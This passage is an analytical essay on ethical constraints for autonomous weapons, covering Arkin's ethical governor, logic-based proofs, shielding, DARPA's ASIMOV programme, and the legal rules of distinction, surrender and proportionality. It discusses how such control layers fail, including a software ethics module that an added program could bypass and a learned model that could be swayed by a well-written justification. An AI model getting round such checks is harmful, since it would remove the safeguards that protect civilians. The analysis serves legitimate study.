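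Arkin wanted a robot to check each attack against many rules at once. In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. He planned to survey opinion on lethal robots, then design a system and build a working prototype. The design's central component is the ethical governor, which checks each lethal action the rest of the robot proposes and blocks those that break its coded rules. He named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

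### Arkin's notation

Arkin treats a robot as a collection of behaviours, each of which turns a stimulus into a response. Briggs (2010) sets out the notation in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of class slides on Arkin's book of the same name. A behaviour β turns a stimulus *s* = (*p*, λ) into a response *r*, where *p* is the class that the robot's software assigns to an object, such as "combatant" or "non-combatant", and λ is the certainty of that classification. If λ is below a threshold τ, the response is null, and the robot does nothing about that object. For example, if the mission's planners have set τ at 0.95 and the software labels a vehicle a tank with a certainty of 0.9, an "attack tanks" behaviour would leave the vehicle alone.

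A robot usually runs several behaviours at once, perhaps one to follow a route, one to avoid hills and one to attack tanks. Arkin multiplies each behaviour's response by a weight and combines them into a single overt response, ρ, which is what the robot actually does:

ρ = C(G ∗ B(S))

S is the list of current stimuli, B the list of behaviours, G the list of weights, and C the function that combines the results.

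The set of all overt responses is P. It contains P_lethal, the responses that use lethal force, and P_lethal in turn contains P_l-ethical, the lethal responses that Arkin counts as permitted. A lethal response belongs to P_l-ethical if it satisfies a set of constraints that he derives from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. (He calls this set C as well, so the letter has two meanings.) Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. Lethal responses that fail the constraints make up P_l-unethical, and the design goal fits on one line:

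{∀ρ | ρ ∉ P_l-unethical}

The robot must never carry out an unethical lethal response. If it proposes one, the governor replaces it with the null response.

A robot that never fires meets this goal, so meeting it doesn't show that the robot is useful. The goal is also limited by what the robot can sense. Arkin defines the permitted set over all "discernible" situations, meaning those that the robot can tell apart. If its sensors cannot distinguish a man who has dropped his rifle from one who is still holding it, the two count as the same situation in the formula, and no constraint can treat them differently.

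### Why the robot needs an order to fire

Arkin's robot needs more than legal permission to fire. In an interview with Ubois for the Bassetti Foundation, an Italian body that studies responsible innovation, he explained that he starts by assuming the robot may carry a weapon but may never fire it by itself. He then lists the circumstances in which the law forbids firing. Finally, he looks for a few easily recognized circumstances in which the rules of engagement oblige the robot to fire. His tentative example was returning fire inside a kill zone, an area where the mission's orders provide for attacks, after an electronic check that the shooter is not on the robot's own side.

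The robot may use lethal force only if no active prohibition forbids it and at least one active obligation requires it. If an enemy lorry is alone on an empty road, no prohibition applies, but the robot still may not attack unless its orders cover lorries.

Arkin has practical reasons for letting a robot shoot only when it is obliged to. Programmers will forget things, and if they forget an obligation, the robot only fails to shoot. He told Ubois that losing a robot means nothing to him, so he can accept one that often holds its fire. The rule also means that every shot can be traced to a person, because somebody must have issued the order that obliged the robot to take it.

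The obligation test also answers part of the worry that a robot would kill every lawful target it found, including the soldier bathing in the river. The robot would spare him if no order covered him. But the test helps less the more broadly the commander writes the order. The obligation in Arkin's demonstration was "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which leaves the robot no discretion. Under an equally broad order about enemy soldiers, the robot would kill the bather.

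Forgotten prohibitions are more dangerous. If nobody has coded a rule about ambulances and a broad order covers all vehicles on a road, the governor will not stop an attack on an ambulance. Requiring an order reduces this danger only when the order is narrow.

### What the governor does, step by step

Arkin's team at Georgia Tech published a prototype in 2009. It stores each constraint as a record with fields for its type (prohibition or obligation), the law or order it comes from, whether it is active, a description for human readers, and a logical formula for the program. Rules from the law of war stay in long-term memory from one mission to the next, while rules of engagement for the current mission go into short-term memory. Changing the legal rules requires what the team calls two-key permission, but operators can override a constraint through the field that marks it as active.

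The governor works only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and a person has accepted responsibility. It then goes through these steps:

1. The robot's behavioural controller proposes a lethal act, such as bombing a convoy.
2. An evidence generator turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into short statements, such as "target is in the kill zone", and puts them in a shared memory. It redoes this work each time the controller proposes something.
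3. The governor checks that the certainty of the target's identification is high enough.
4. A logic program compares the statements with every active prohibition. If any prohibition is true, the governor blocks the attack.
5. The same program looks for an active obligation that is true. If there is none, the governor blocks the attack.
6. A collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release position that would do an acceptable amount of harm.
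7. A gate between the controller and the weapons lets the attack through or replaces it with something non-lethal. After a refusal, the governor reports the constraint that failed, so that the robot or its commander can plan again.

When an enemy surrenders or is wounded, a separate branch of the algorithm changes the person's status to non-combatant and sends friendly forces a request to take the person prisoner. This is the right rule, but the program can apply it only after something else has detected the surrender.

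The prototype's logic is simpler than some descriptions of the architecture suggest. Arkin considered deontic logic, a formal logic with symbols for "obligatory" and "forbidden", but the prototype used propositional logic, whose statements are true or false and which has no such symbols. "Prohibition" is a label in the record, and it stops an attack only because the algorithm handles records with that label in a certain way. This is enough for a short list of rules, but such a program can't work out for itself that two orders conflict or that a new order breaks an old law.

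### The search for an acceptable attack

The estimator in step 6 begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries each position from which the aircraft could release that weapon effectively and discards any that would break a prohibition. For the rest, it calculates what Arkin's team calls "carnage", an estimate of damaged buildings and of casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces. It keeps the position with the lowest figure. If that figure is too high for the target's importance, the estimator repeats the process with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

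People decide in advance how much collateral damage is too much. They rate the target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and a table sets the most collateral damage allowed at each level: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Arkin's team said these values were purely hypothetical. Many lawyers doubt that any such table could express the rule of proportionality.

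Arkin meant this search to carry out a principle of the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. Arkin told Ubois that under the traditional doctrine of double effect, an attacker must not aim at civilians but may carry out an attack expected to kill some. Walzer's doctrine of "double intention" adds that the attacker must also try to minimize those deaths.

The published search minimizes harm for one weapon at a time, starting with the most effective, and stops at the first weapon whose harm is within the table's limit. If a large bomb would kill one civilian and the table allows one death, the search stops without checking whether a small missile would kill nobody. An engineer could easily fix this by having the program compare all the weapons before choosing, but somebody would then have to decide how much effectiveness to give up for each civilian spared. The published algorithm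 doesn't require that decision.

### The demonstration

The team tested the prototype in MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs flew a fixed route over two kill zones. The team set military necessity at 2 because no high-priority targets were thought to be in the area. It also set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

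In the first scenario, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The case resembles a real one from 2006, when American forces watched a large Taliban funeral in Afghanistan through a drone's camera and did not attack. The simulated controller proposed an attack. The evidence generator produced statements that the target was a group of soldiers, that the drone had identified it, that it was in the kill zone, and that it was close to a cultural landmark. One of the prohibitions had this formula:

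TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Both parts were true, so the governor blocked the attack and told the planning software why.

This outcome depended on two choices the programmers made in translating the law. The rule protects cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, and they counted a cemetery as such property. They also replaced a ban on attacking the property with a ban on attacking anyone near it. The coded rule is stricter than the law of armed conflict, which doesn't make enemy troops immune when they stand near a museum, although an attacker must take the museum into account. The stricter rule makes sense for a robot that can wait, but an enemy who found out about it could protect his tanks by parking them in cemeteries.

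In the second scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, and the order to engage convoys applied. The estimator chose the GBU-12. It rejected a release position from which the blast would damage the hospital, and kept searching until it found one from which the blast would damage neither building. The bomb might still kill the people in the taxi. Low collateral damage was acceptable at necessity level 2, so the governor permitted the attack.

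The team's weapon figures make this choice look worse. They gave the GBU-12 a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and assumed that it could kill non-combatants up to 2,000 feet away. They gave a Hellfire a 20% chance and assumed that it endangered non-combatants only within 20 feet. If the shots were independent, four Hellfires would have had about a 59% chance of at least one success, quite possibly without damaging the taxi. A commander might still have preferred the bomb, but the program never compared the two options.

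In the same figures, structural damage extends no more than 500 feet from the bomb. A hospital 600 feet away would therefore pass the test for building damage. Its patients would be well within the casualty radius, but they would be counted only as part of the carnage.

In these tests, the governor applied the rules in the right order, refused one attack, and found a release position that spared two buildings. But it relied on facts that people had supplied. The team had entered the kill zones, the necessity rating and the weapon effects, and the simulator provided the landmarks and a clearly identified taxi. Neither scenario included a surrender. Arkin's team called accurate identification of targets a major assumption of its research, and it had not yet chosen a method for combining the drone's own data with outside intelligence.

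A computer can therefore apply this kind of rule if it has the correct facts, and few critics of the idea had denied this. In the conclusion that Schneier reproduces, Arkin himself lists unsolved problems, including turning treaties into a form that machines can use and recognizing targets better than existing software could.

The prohibition works only if the system recognizes the cemetery. If the cemetery were missing from the drone's map data, the evidence generator would not produce the statement about a cultural landmark. The prohibition would not be triggered, and the governor would treat the funeral like any other group of soldiers in the kill zone. The algorithm handles missing data about a landmark the same way as data showing that there is none.

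### Shaping behaviour beforehand and restricting it afterwards

The governor acts after the robot has proposed an attack. Arkin also wanted to prevent the robot from proposing unethical attacks, using a part of the design called ethical behavioural control. Engineers write each behaviour so that no stimulus can make it produce an unethical lethal response. For instance, an "attack tanks" behaviour might only produce attacks on vehicles inside the kill zone.

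Arkin described this as a set of initial thoughts that needed further research. It could not replace the governor anyway, because the robot combines the outputs of several behaviours and something has to check the final result. One behaviour might choose a lawful aim point and another might steer the aircraft round a hill, and together they could send the bomb over a village.

The ethical adaptor works after the robot has done harm. Following a mission, it reviews what happened and adjusts the system to make a repeat less likely. During a mission it keeps a running score that Arkin calls guilt, and applies this rule:

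IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

The score is a weighted sum of harmful events, such as civilian deaths, multiplied by a factor that is lower on missions of high military necessity. Once the score passes a maximum, the robot can't use lethal force.

Calling this guilt overstates it, but a cut-off is a good idea. A drone with faulty recognition software may repeat the same mistake at every farm on its route, and the adaptor could stop it after the first. But the adaptor works only if the system detects that the dead were civilians. If the software misidentified a farmer as a fighter before the strike, it may well do so afterwards, and then the score stays at zero. The scaling factor is also worrying because it weakens both safeguards on important missions. The governor allows more collateral damage in each attack, and the adaptor allows more in total.

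Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, add a responsibility advisor to this architecture. It requires human operators to accept responsibility before a mission begins.

### Asking the weapon for much less

In *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021), Jason Scholz, an Australian defence scientist, and Jai Galliott, a military ethicist, propose a far less demanding design that only recognizes what nobody may attack. They contrast it with designs like Arkin's, which try to make every decision ethical. Their weapon would look for things such as a red cross, a protected building or clear signs of surrender, and would not attack if it found one. A person could still choose the target, so the constraint would suit an ordinary guided missile as well as an autonomous weapon system.

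In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for another building. The charity had already given the hospital's coordinates to American forces, so a computer could have stopped the attack by comparing the aim point with an up-to-date list of protected places, without needing to understand anything about the battle.

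Scholz and Galliott's design gives a limited guarantee that the weapon will not attack anything it recognizes from its list. This is useful because a standard emblem is easier to recognize than a civilian, and a false alarm usually means one missed shot. The design assumes that the sensor has a clear view, that the list is up to date, and that the enemy does not paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks. Some armies would do this even though the law forbids it. The design could also require a second sign, such as a registered location, before the weapon holds back, but a field hospital that had moved that morning would then lose its protection.

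Most civilians don't wear an emblem, so this constraint wouldn't protect a farmer in a field, a family in a car or a boy on a motorbike. It can make a lawful weapon safer, but it isn't enough to make an autonomous weapon lawful, because a person or a machine must still apply the rule of distinction to everyone who isn't on the list.

### Proof before action

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, logicians at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, want a robot to act only when it can prove that the action is permissible under a code that people have chosen. The code consists of axioms in a deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission. When the robot plans an action, a theorem prover tries to derive the action's permissibility from the code and the robot's information about the situation. If it succeeds, engineers and lawyers can read the proof.

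This shifts the burden of proof. An attack passes the check for prohibitions in Arkin's governor unless the governor finds one that applies. A prover must show that the attack is permitted, so if the rule says that no cultural landmark may be near the target, the robot must first establish that there isn't one. This makes the unmapped cemetery less of a danger. But programmers could easily undo this by adding an axiom that anything missing from the map does not exist, and they would be tempted to, because otherwise the robot might never prove that it could fire.

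*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* uses a rich logic of this kind, the "deontic cognitive event calculus", which has symbols for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. An obligation has the form O(*a*, *t*, φ, γ), meaning that agent *a* at time *t* ought to bring about γ when condition φ holds. If φ is equivalent to another condition ψ, an obligation under φ is also an obligation under ψ, so describing the situation in other words doesn't remove the duty. The calculus also has a symbol that an agent uses to refer to itself. Without it, a drone's software could contain the belief that drone 7 must hold its fire, but never connect this with the fact that it is controlling drone 7.

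A further rule links duty to intention. If an agent believes that φ holds, believes that it ought to do something when φ holds, and really has that obligation, then it knows that it intends to do it. The logic therefore rules out a robot that recognizes a real duty but doesn't intend to fulfil it. The reasoning is arranged in layers on top of the robot's ordinary software. The lowest layer is quick and modelled on a framework for processing unstructured information, and the highest is a logic that can handle complicated conditional statements.

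In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (2015), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also argue that the ethical reasoning should be placed at a low level, between the robot's hardware and the programs that control it. If the ethical module is just another program, someone can add a new program that bypasses it. A low-level check is more secure, though anyone able to replace the operating system could still remove it.

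A proof that an attack is permissible is a stronger guarantee than Arkin's, but it holds only if the axioms express the law correctly and the robot's information is true. A flawless proof is worthless if it assumes that a man is carrying a rifle when he is carrying a spade. In expressive logics, there is also no program that can always determine in finite time whether a proof exists. A robot could stop searching after two seconds and hold its fire, which would be acceptable for a drone watching a road but not for a ship's gun facing an incoming missile.

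Arkin chose simpler tools. In a Robohub interview (2017), he contrasted his use of predicate logic, which can describe objects and their properties, with Bringsjord's deontic logic. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School avoid the time limit in another way, by checking the mission before launch. They write the mission in a command language for autonomous vehicles and translate it into a formal ontology, a structured description of the mission's parts and how they relate. Software then queries the ontology to see whether the plan is consistent and obeys the ethical constraints, and people can read the same plan. This check works well for mistakes in the plan, such as sending a drone across a border, but it can't deal with a car that arrives after takeoff.

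### Limits on area, time and target type

Armies already use simpler limits. An operator can give a loitering munition a search area, a time limit and a type of target. If it finds no such target in time, it returns, crashes somewhere harmless or destroys itself.

States have written such limits into treaties. The 1996 version of the CCW's protocol on mines allows no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. An engineer can build to this specification and an inspector can test it, but nothing comparable exists for the rule of proportionality. The US directive on autonomous weapons sets similar but vaguer limits. It calls for systems that finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that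 stop or seek further instructions if they can't.

These constraints limit how much can go wrong. A munition with one warhead can carry out only one mistaken attack, however bad its software is. If its operator halves the radius of the search area from two kilometres to one, the area falls from about 12.6 to 3.1 square kilometres. If a civilian car enters the area every five minutes on average, a twenty-minute search will expose about four cars to the risk of attack, and a two-minute search will usually expose none.

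Limits on where and when a weapon can operate are reliable because clocks and navigation systems measure simple things. But jamming or false satellite signals can make the weapon miscalculate its position, which is a serious problem when the enemy knows that it depends on those signals. Designers can add a second way of navigating, and can also make the weapon disarm when the two position estimates disagree.

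A limit on target type is much less reliable than the others, though treaty drafts and military manuals tend to list them together. It works only as well as the software that recognizes the type. A munition that homes in on the signals of one model of air-defence radar is detecting something fairly distinctive, but one that uses a camera to look for "military vehicles" has the same recognition problem as Arkin's drone.

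All of these limits also depend on the commander knowing who is in the area. She may choose a valley that is empty at noon, and refugees may walk into it an hour later. The weapon may then attack them, even if it stays inside its area and stops on time. A short time limit helps because her information has less time to go out of date.

### Models that learn the rules

A newer option is a learned model, which, unlike the designs so far, can learn the law from examples. Such a model is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of internal numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules that someone wrote line by line. Engineers can give it the rules of engagement as text and ask whether a proposed strike complies. They can also train it by showing it many cases with the right answers, or by rewarding lawful choices and penalizing unlawful ones.

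Penalizing a model in training for unlawful attacks discourages them but does not prohibit them. Suppose a model earns 10 points for destroying a rocket launcher and loses 100 for hitting a clinic. If a target has a 95% chance of being a launcher and a 5% chance of being a clinic, attacking it earns 4.5 points on average, so training pushes the model towards attacking. A larger penalty reduces the risk the model will accept, but not to zero, and if the penalty is large enough the model may learn never to fire.

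Written principles can do better than a points system. In constitutional AI, a method published in 2022 by researchers at the company Anthropic, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, then trains on the improved versions. A developer could in theory put the law of armed conflict on such a list. The model might then handle cases that nobody had thought to code. For example, it might advise against shooting the ten-year-old girl carrying shells, because its training text contains much about how people regard children.

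A trained model contains no explicit rule that would stop an unlawful attack. Training makes lawful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee one in any particular case, and it relies on the battlefield resembling the training data. The same flexibility that lets a model spare a child might also let it accept a bad justification for a strike, particularly a well-written one.

Combining a learning program with fixed rules avoids part of this problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) describes a "shield" that corrects any action that would break safety rules written in formal logic, while leaving the program free to learn everything else. Arkin's governor has much the same place in his architecture. The shield guarantees compliance only with the rules it is given, and only if its model of the world is accurate. In a weapon, a learned model could propose attacks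 and a simpler program could block those outside a permitted area, but that rule would not protect a farmer inside it.

### Current proposals and DARPA's ASIMOV programme

Proposals since 2025 differ over how much legal reasoning to give the machine. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. It covers AI agents generally, including those that governments might use, and such an agent would have to interpret the law for itself in each new case. For weapons, the Geneva experts' draft of December 2025 instead leaves the legal duties with people and relies on the limits they set. The Geneva approach is safer for a weapon in use today, because an army can check whether a machine keeps to a time limit far more easily than whether it interprets a treaty correctly.

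In January 2024, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, invited bids for a research programme with *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). According to the programme's web page, *ASIMOV*, researchers are to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a use of autonomy is and how ready a particular system is for that use.

In December 2024, DARPA announced that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. One, worth $8 million, went to COVAR, a company in Virginia, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. Another went to academics at Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, as ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports.

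ASIMOV's benchmarks separate the difficulty of a task from the quality of the machine, which suits a requirement that applies to robots role by role. A navy might accept a system for the open sea, where difficulty is low, and reject the same system for a harbour. The benchmarks would not themselves stop a weapon from doing anything. Arkin's architecture could also use such measurements, because someone has to choose the certainty threshold τ for each mission and his notation does not specify how.

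Reducing a complicated record to one score is risky, because a system might do well on average across a hundred scenarios and still fail in every one where somebody surrenders. A list of the failures would be much more useful than the average for building constraints, because an engineer could turn each failure into a prohibition or a limit on where the weapon may go.

### Vetoing and judging

The designs differ most in whether they block attacks or choose them. A veto blocks or allows attacks that the rest of the weapon proposes. If those proposals stay the same, even a veto that works badly can't add an unlawful attack, though it might block a lawful one that would have saved lives. A system that chooses targets has to weigh the value of destroying an ammunition lorry against the harm to the people asleep beside it. If it does this badly, it can kill people whom a simpler weapon would never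 have aimed at.

Arkin's governor acts as a veto when it refuses to bomb a cemetery. It only compares numbers when it picks a bomb and a release position for attacking a convoy and accepts the likely deaths of the people in a taxi, though it appears to be judging. People had already decided how much the convoy mattered when they assigned it a military necessity of 2. If the convoy had turned round and begun to retreat, the number would have stayed at 2 until somebody changed it.

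The claim that a veto can only help also depends on people continuing to use the weapon as they did before. Suppose a commander sends a drone only over open desert, where it makes one unlawful attack in a hundred missions. Her engineers then add a veto that blocks nine unlawful attacks out of ten. This reassures her, and she starts sending the drone over towns, where it would make twenty unlawful attacks in a hundred missions without the veto. The veto blocks eighteen of them, leaving two, which is twice as many as the drone made over the desert with no veto.

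## Whether a machine can apply distinction, proportionality and precautions

A drone that does little harm over open desert may be unlawful over a town, and much of the argument about machines and the law of armed conflict depends on which setting people have in mind. Human Rights Watch's *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012) announced *Losing Humanity*, a report the group produced with a law clinic at Harvard. *Losing Humanity* concluded that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to follow the rules of distinction and proportionality, and it called on governments to ban them in advance. Some scholars also insist that no autonomous weapon will ever comply, and *Beyond the Ban* calls them "techno-pessimists".

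Three months later, Schmitt (2013), who headed the international law department at the US Naval War College, replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that the report confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. A weapon is unlawful in itself if its users could not aim it at a lawful target in any of its intended circumstances. Otherwise, its lawfulness depends on how it is used. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were very inaccurate, but an army could lawfully fire them at troops in open desert. Iraq broke the law when it fired them towards cities, because they could not reliably hit the military targets there.

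Schmitt concludes that a weapon can be lawful even if it cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. An army could send it against a tank formation in a remote desert, or a navy could use it far from shipping routes, as long as its range or programming keeps it there.

He is right about the law, but his argument supports robots less than it seems to. He agrees that an anti-personnel weapon designed for towns is unlawful in itself if it can't distinguish civilians from fighters. So the two sides disagree mainly about what engineers will achieve, and about whether armies will use desert weapons only in the desert. The Scud attacks on cities are a reason to doubt that they will, since the fact that the missiles could be used lawfully elsewhere did not protect the residents.

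A writer on Lawfare, a website about national security law, went further than Schmitt and argued that taking the proposed ban seriously could erode distinction and proportionality. That would be a real harm if the banned weapon spared more civilians than the weapons armies used instead. We can't tell whether it would without looking at what each rule requires.

### Distinction

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a war to "at all times distinguish" civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones. Objects can often be recognized by their shape, sound or radar signal, but people are harder to tell apart. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests that a robot might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This would probably work quite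 well between two trench lines, but in a district where shepherds carry rifles, it would mistake them for soldiers.

The rule also depends on what people are doing. Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Suppose a farmer buries a bomb beside a road on Monday night because an armed group has paid him. On Tuesday he digs a drainage ditch beside the same road with the same spade. The enemy may attack him on Monday night but not on Tuesday. If he has a continuous fighting role in the group, though, the Red Cross's 2009 guidance would allow an attack on Tuesday as well. A camera image, however sharp, can't show whether he may be attacked, because that depends on what he did before and for whom.

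Human Rights Watch objected, in a passage that Schmitt quotes, that robots would lack the "human qualities necessary to assess an individual's intentions". Schmitt answers that crews already attack without such insight. Fighter pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see, and nobody seriously claims those missiles are unlawful. He adds that seeing a target doesn't always help crews identify it. In 1994 two American F-15s made a close visual pass over two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, and the pilots still took them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down.

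The missile example helps with aircraft, which rarely change from civilian to military and back within hours, but not with the farmer. The Black Hawk case shows that people make terrible mistakes, not that a machine would have made fewer. A better defence of the machine is that a soldier on a hillside wouldn't know about Monday night either. Both would need intelligence reports, which a robot can receive, although the soldier can also walk down and look in the ditch.

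Schmitt also points to sensors that can measure an object's size and speed, identify its material, listen to its surroundings and intercept its signals, and to machines that can watch one target for hours. Defenders of autonomous weapons still rely on technical progress of this kind. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) addresses the objection that these weapons miss the subtle cues that separate civilians and surrendering soldiers from active fighters. It grants that the weapons have "very real limitations" but still presents them as a step towards less brutal war. Long observation is the most promising of these advantages, because watching a man for days gives more evidence of whether he is a civilian than a brief sighting does. But an army must first decide whom to watch, and a munition with twenty minutes of fuel can't watch anyone for that long.

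The Protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Schmitt takes this to mean doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances, given the danger to his own troops, the target's value and the chance of another opportunity. A machine could calculate the probability that somebody is a lawful target. The probability would fall if its sensors indicated a child and rise if they detected a missile launch. People would have to decide how much doubt is too much, and he thinks they could accept more in heavy fighting than in a quiet district. He admits that measuring doubt precisely and allowing for each situation will be very challenging.

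### Why a good classifier fails in a town

Even an excellent classifier (software that sorts people into fighters and civilians) can leave a great deal of doubt about whether a person it flags is a fighter. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them fighters, a classifier that catches 99% of fighters and wrongly flags only 1% of civilians would flag 99 fighters and 99 of the 9,900 civilians if it scanned everyone. Half of the people it flagged would be civilians.

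The general formula for the share of flagged people who really are fighters is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *r* the share of fighters that the software catches, and *f* the share of civilians that it wrongly flags. All of the figures below are invented, and each row assumes 10,000 people and a catch rate of 99%.

| Place | Fighters present | Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
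|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 100 | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| Town, better software | 100 | 0.1% | 99 | about 10 | 9% |
| Contested district | 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| Front line | 9,000 | 1% | 8,910 | 10 | 0.1% |

When the same software identifies someone as a fighter, it is nearly always right on the front line but right no more than half the time in the town. Cutting its false alarms to a tenth would make its identifications in the town more reliable by about as much as if ten times as many fighters were there.

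This can make Arkin's certainty threshold, τ, unreliable. Suppose engineers test the software on equal numbers of fighters and civilians. Then 99% of the people it flags are fighters, so the engineers may set it to report a certainty of 0.99 whenever it flags somebody. In the town, the correct figure would be 0.5, because only half the people it flagged would be fighters. If τ were 0.95, all of them would pass the certainty check, including the civilians.

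A defender can fairly reply that the same arithmetic applies to soldiers, and that a sensible army would check only people near a mortar, for example, where a much larger share are fighters, rather than scan a whole town and shoot everyone its software flagged. The army could also add a second check. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, both checks would flag about 98 fighters and one civilian.

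But sensors and human reviewers may not err independently. A man carrying a drainpipe may look like a man with a rocket launcher on video, on radar and to a tired sergeant. The only convincing evidence of a weapon's reliability is its error rate among the sort of people it will be used around. The law gives no percentage at which doubt begins, but a reasonable attacker would surely hesitate at a 50% chance that the person is a civilian.

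### Surrender

Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on a person who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as *hors de combat*. The term covers anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" and does not then fight or try to escape. Sparrow thinks robots may learn to tell tanks from lorries long before they can recognize surrender. A system that can find soldiers in a picture may still fail to notice that they have dropped their rifles, left cover and raised their hands.

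Writing in 2015, he thought even the best software could not reliably recognize objects from a moving machine in ordinary light and varied surroundings. That part of his argument is now dated, because engineers have greatly improved computer vision since then, partly to build driverless cars. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, notes that cars and weapons use very similar vision technology, so civilian progress can improve weapons too. However, the training data may differ, since a car's software learns from a great many examples of pedestrians but probably very few of people climbing out of a trench in smoke.

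Sparrow's other argument has held up better. Forces communicate surrender in ways that vary with the unit and the place. Tank crews usually turn the turret to the rear, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Infantry may wave almost anything, and the Iraqis who surrendered to the Pioneer drone waved bed sheets. The observer has to work out that these people intend to stop fighting and that they intend others to understand this.

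Some people also pretend to surrender to gain an advantage, which is perfidy, a serious breach of the law. If a robot always held its fire when people raised their hands, fighters could raise them whenever it came near and resume fighting when it left. If engineers programmed it to ignore people who had done this once, it might kill them when they were really surrendering. Wrongly holding fire is much less serious, since the army loses an opportunity and perhaps a robot. But commanders who kept losing robots this way would be tempted to ask for ones that ignore people who have faked surrender before.

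Most robots can't take prisoners either. Sparrow points out that soldiers who surrendered to a robot when no troops were near enough to collect them would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Each side might then regard any surrender to a robot as a trick, which he thinks would be disastrous.

Sparrow offers three possible standards for how often a robot may miss a surrender: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. He leaves the choice open and writes as a philosopher, not a lawyer. Article 41 seems to favour reasonable effort, because it covers people whom an attacker *should* recognize as well as those he does. But it was written for human attackers, and it isn't clear whether "should" refers to what an attentive soldier would see or what the robot's sensors could detect. What the soldier would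 see is the better test, because otherwise an army could reduce its duties by buying worse sensors.

Engineers could avoid some of the difficulty by building a robot that fires only at people who are shooting, because it would hardly ever hit anyone who is surrendering. Sparrow notes that the enemy would soon learn to stop shooting when the robot came near, and he thinks this would remove much of its military value. But a robot that stops enemy fire by flying past is still worth having.

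Armies could also agree on an electronic beacon that means "we surrender". Sparrow can imagine beacons on ships and tanks but not on every militiaman. Robots would also still have to recognise white flags and raised hands unless states stopped accepting these as surrender to a robot. Soldiers who had lost their beacon could then not surrender to a robot at all. The proposal relieves the attacker of the duty to recognise surrender by requiring the people under attack to keep a working beacon.

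Sparrow thinks the most promising approach is to restrict autonomous weapons to kinds of fighting where surrender is easy to recognize or where no convention for it exists. Software can detect flags and lights on ships fairly easily, and aircraft in combat have no widely agreed way to surrender. The restriction would rule out infantry combat in towns and jungles, where surrender is hardest to recognize.

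### Proportionality

Under the rule of proportionality, the expected civilian harm must not be "excessive" compared with the anticipated military advantage. Software can do part of this assessment by estimating the harm. Some armed forces already use a procedure called the collateral damage estimate methodology, which estimates casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that civilians are inside. Schmitt expects a machine to make these estimates about as reliably as the present procedure, which depends heavily on algorithms.

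The estimate doesn't settle whether the attack is lawful. Armed forces use it to decide how senior an officer must approve the attack, and that officer then weighs the harm against the advantage. An engineer who wanted to automate this last step might try a simple condition:

*H* ≤ *kA*

Here *H* is the expected civilian harm, *A* the expected military advantage and *k* the amount of harm that a unit of advantage can justify. *H* mixes deaths, injuries and ruined homes, and *A* has no unit. The engineer could measure *A* in soldiers' lives saved, but an army may destroy a bridge to win a battle that costs lives on both sides. No treaty sets a value for *k*.

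The military advantage of an attack also depends on other attacks. Suppose an enemy division can retreat only over two bridges, and a family of six lives beside each. A commander sends one autonomous munition to each bridge. Destroying both would trap the division, but destroying only one would achieve almost nothing because the enemy would use the other. If the first munition misses, the second may be about to kill six people for almost no military advantage. Its cameras can detect the bridge and the house, but not whether the first munition hit its target five miles upstream or whether the commander has a third ready.

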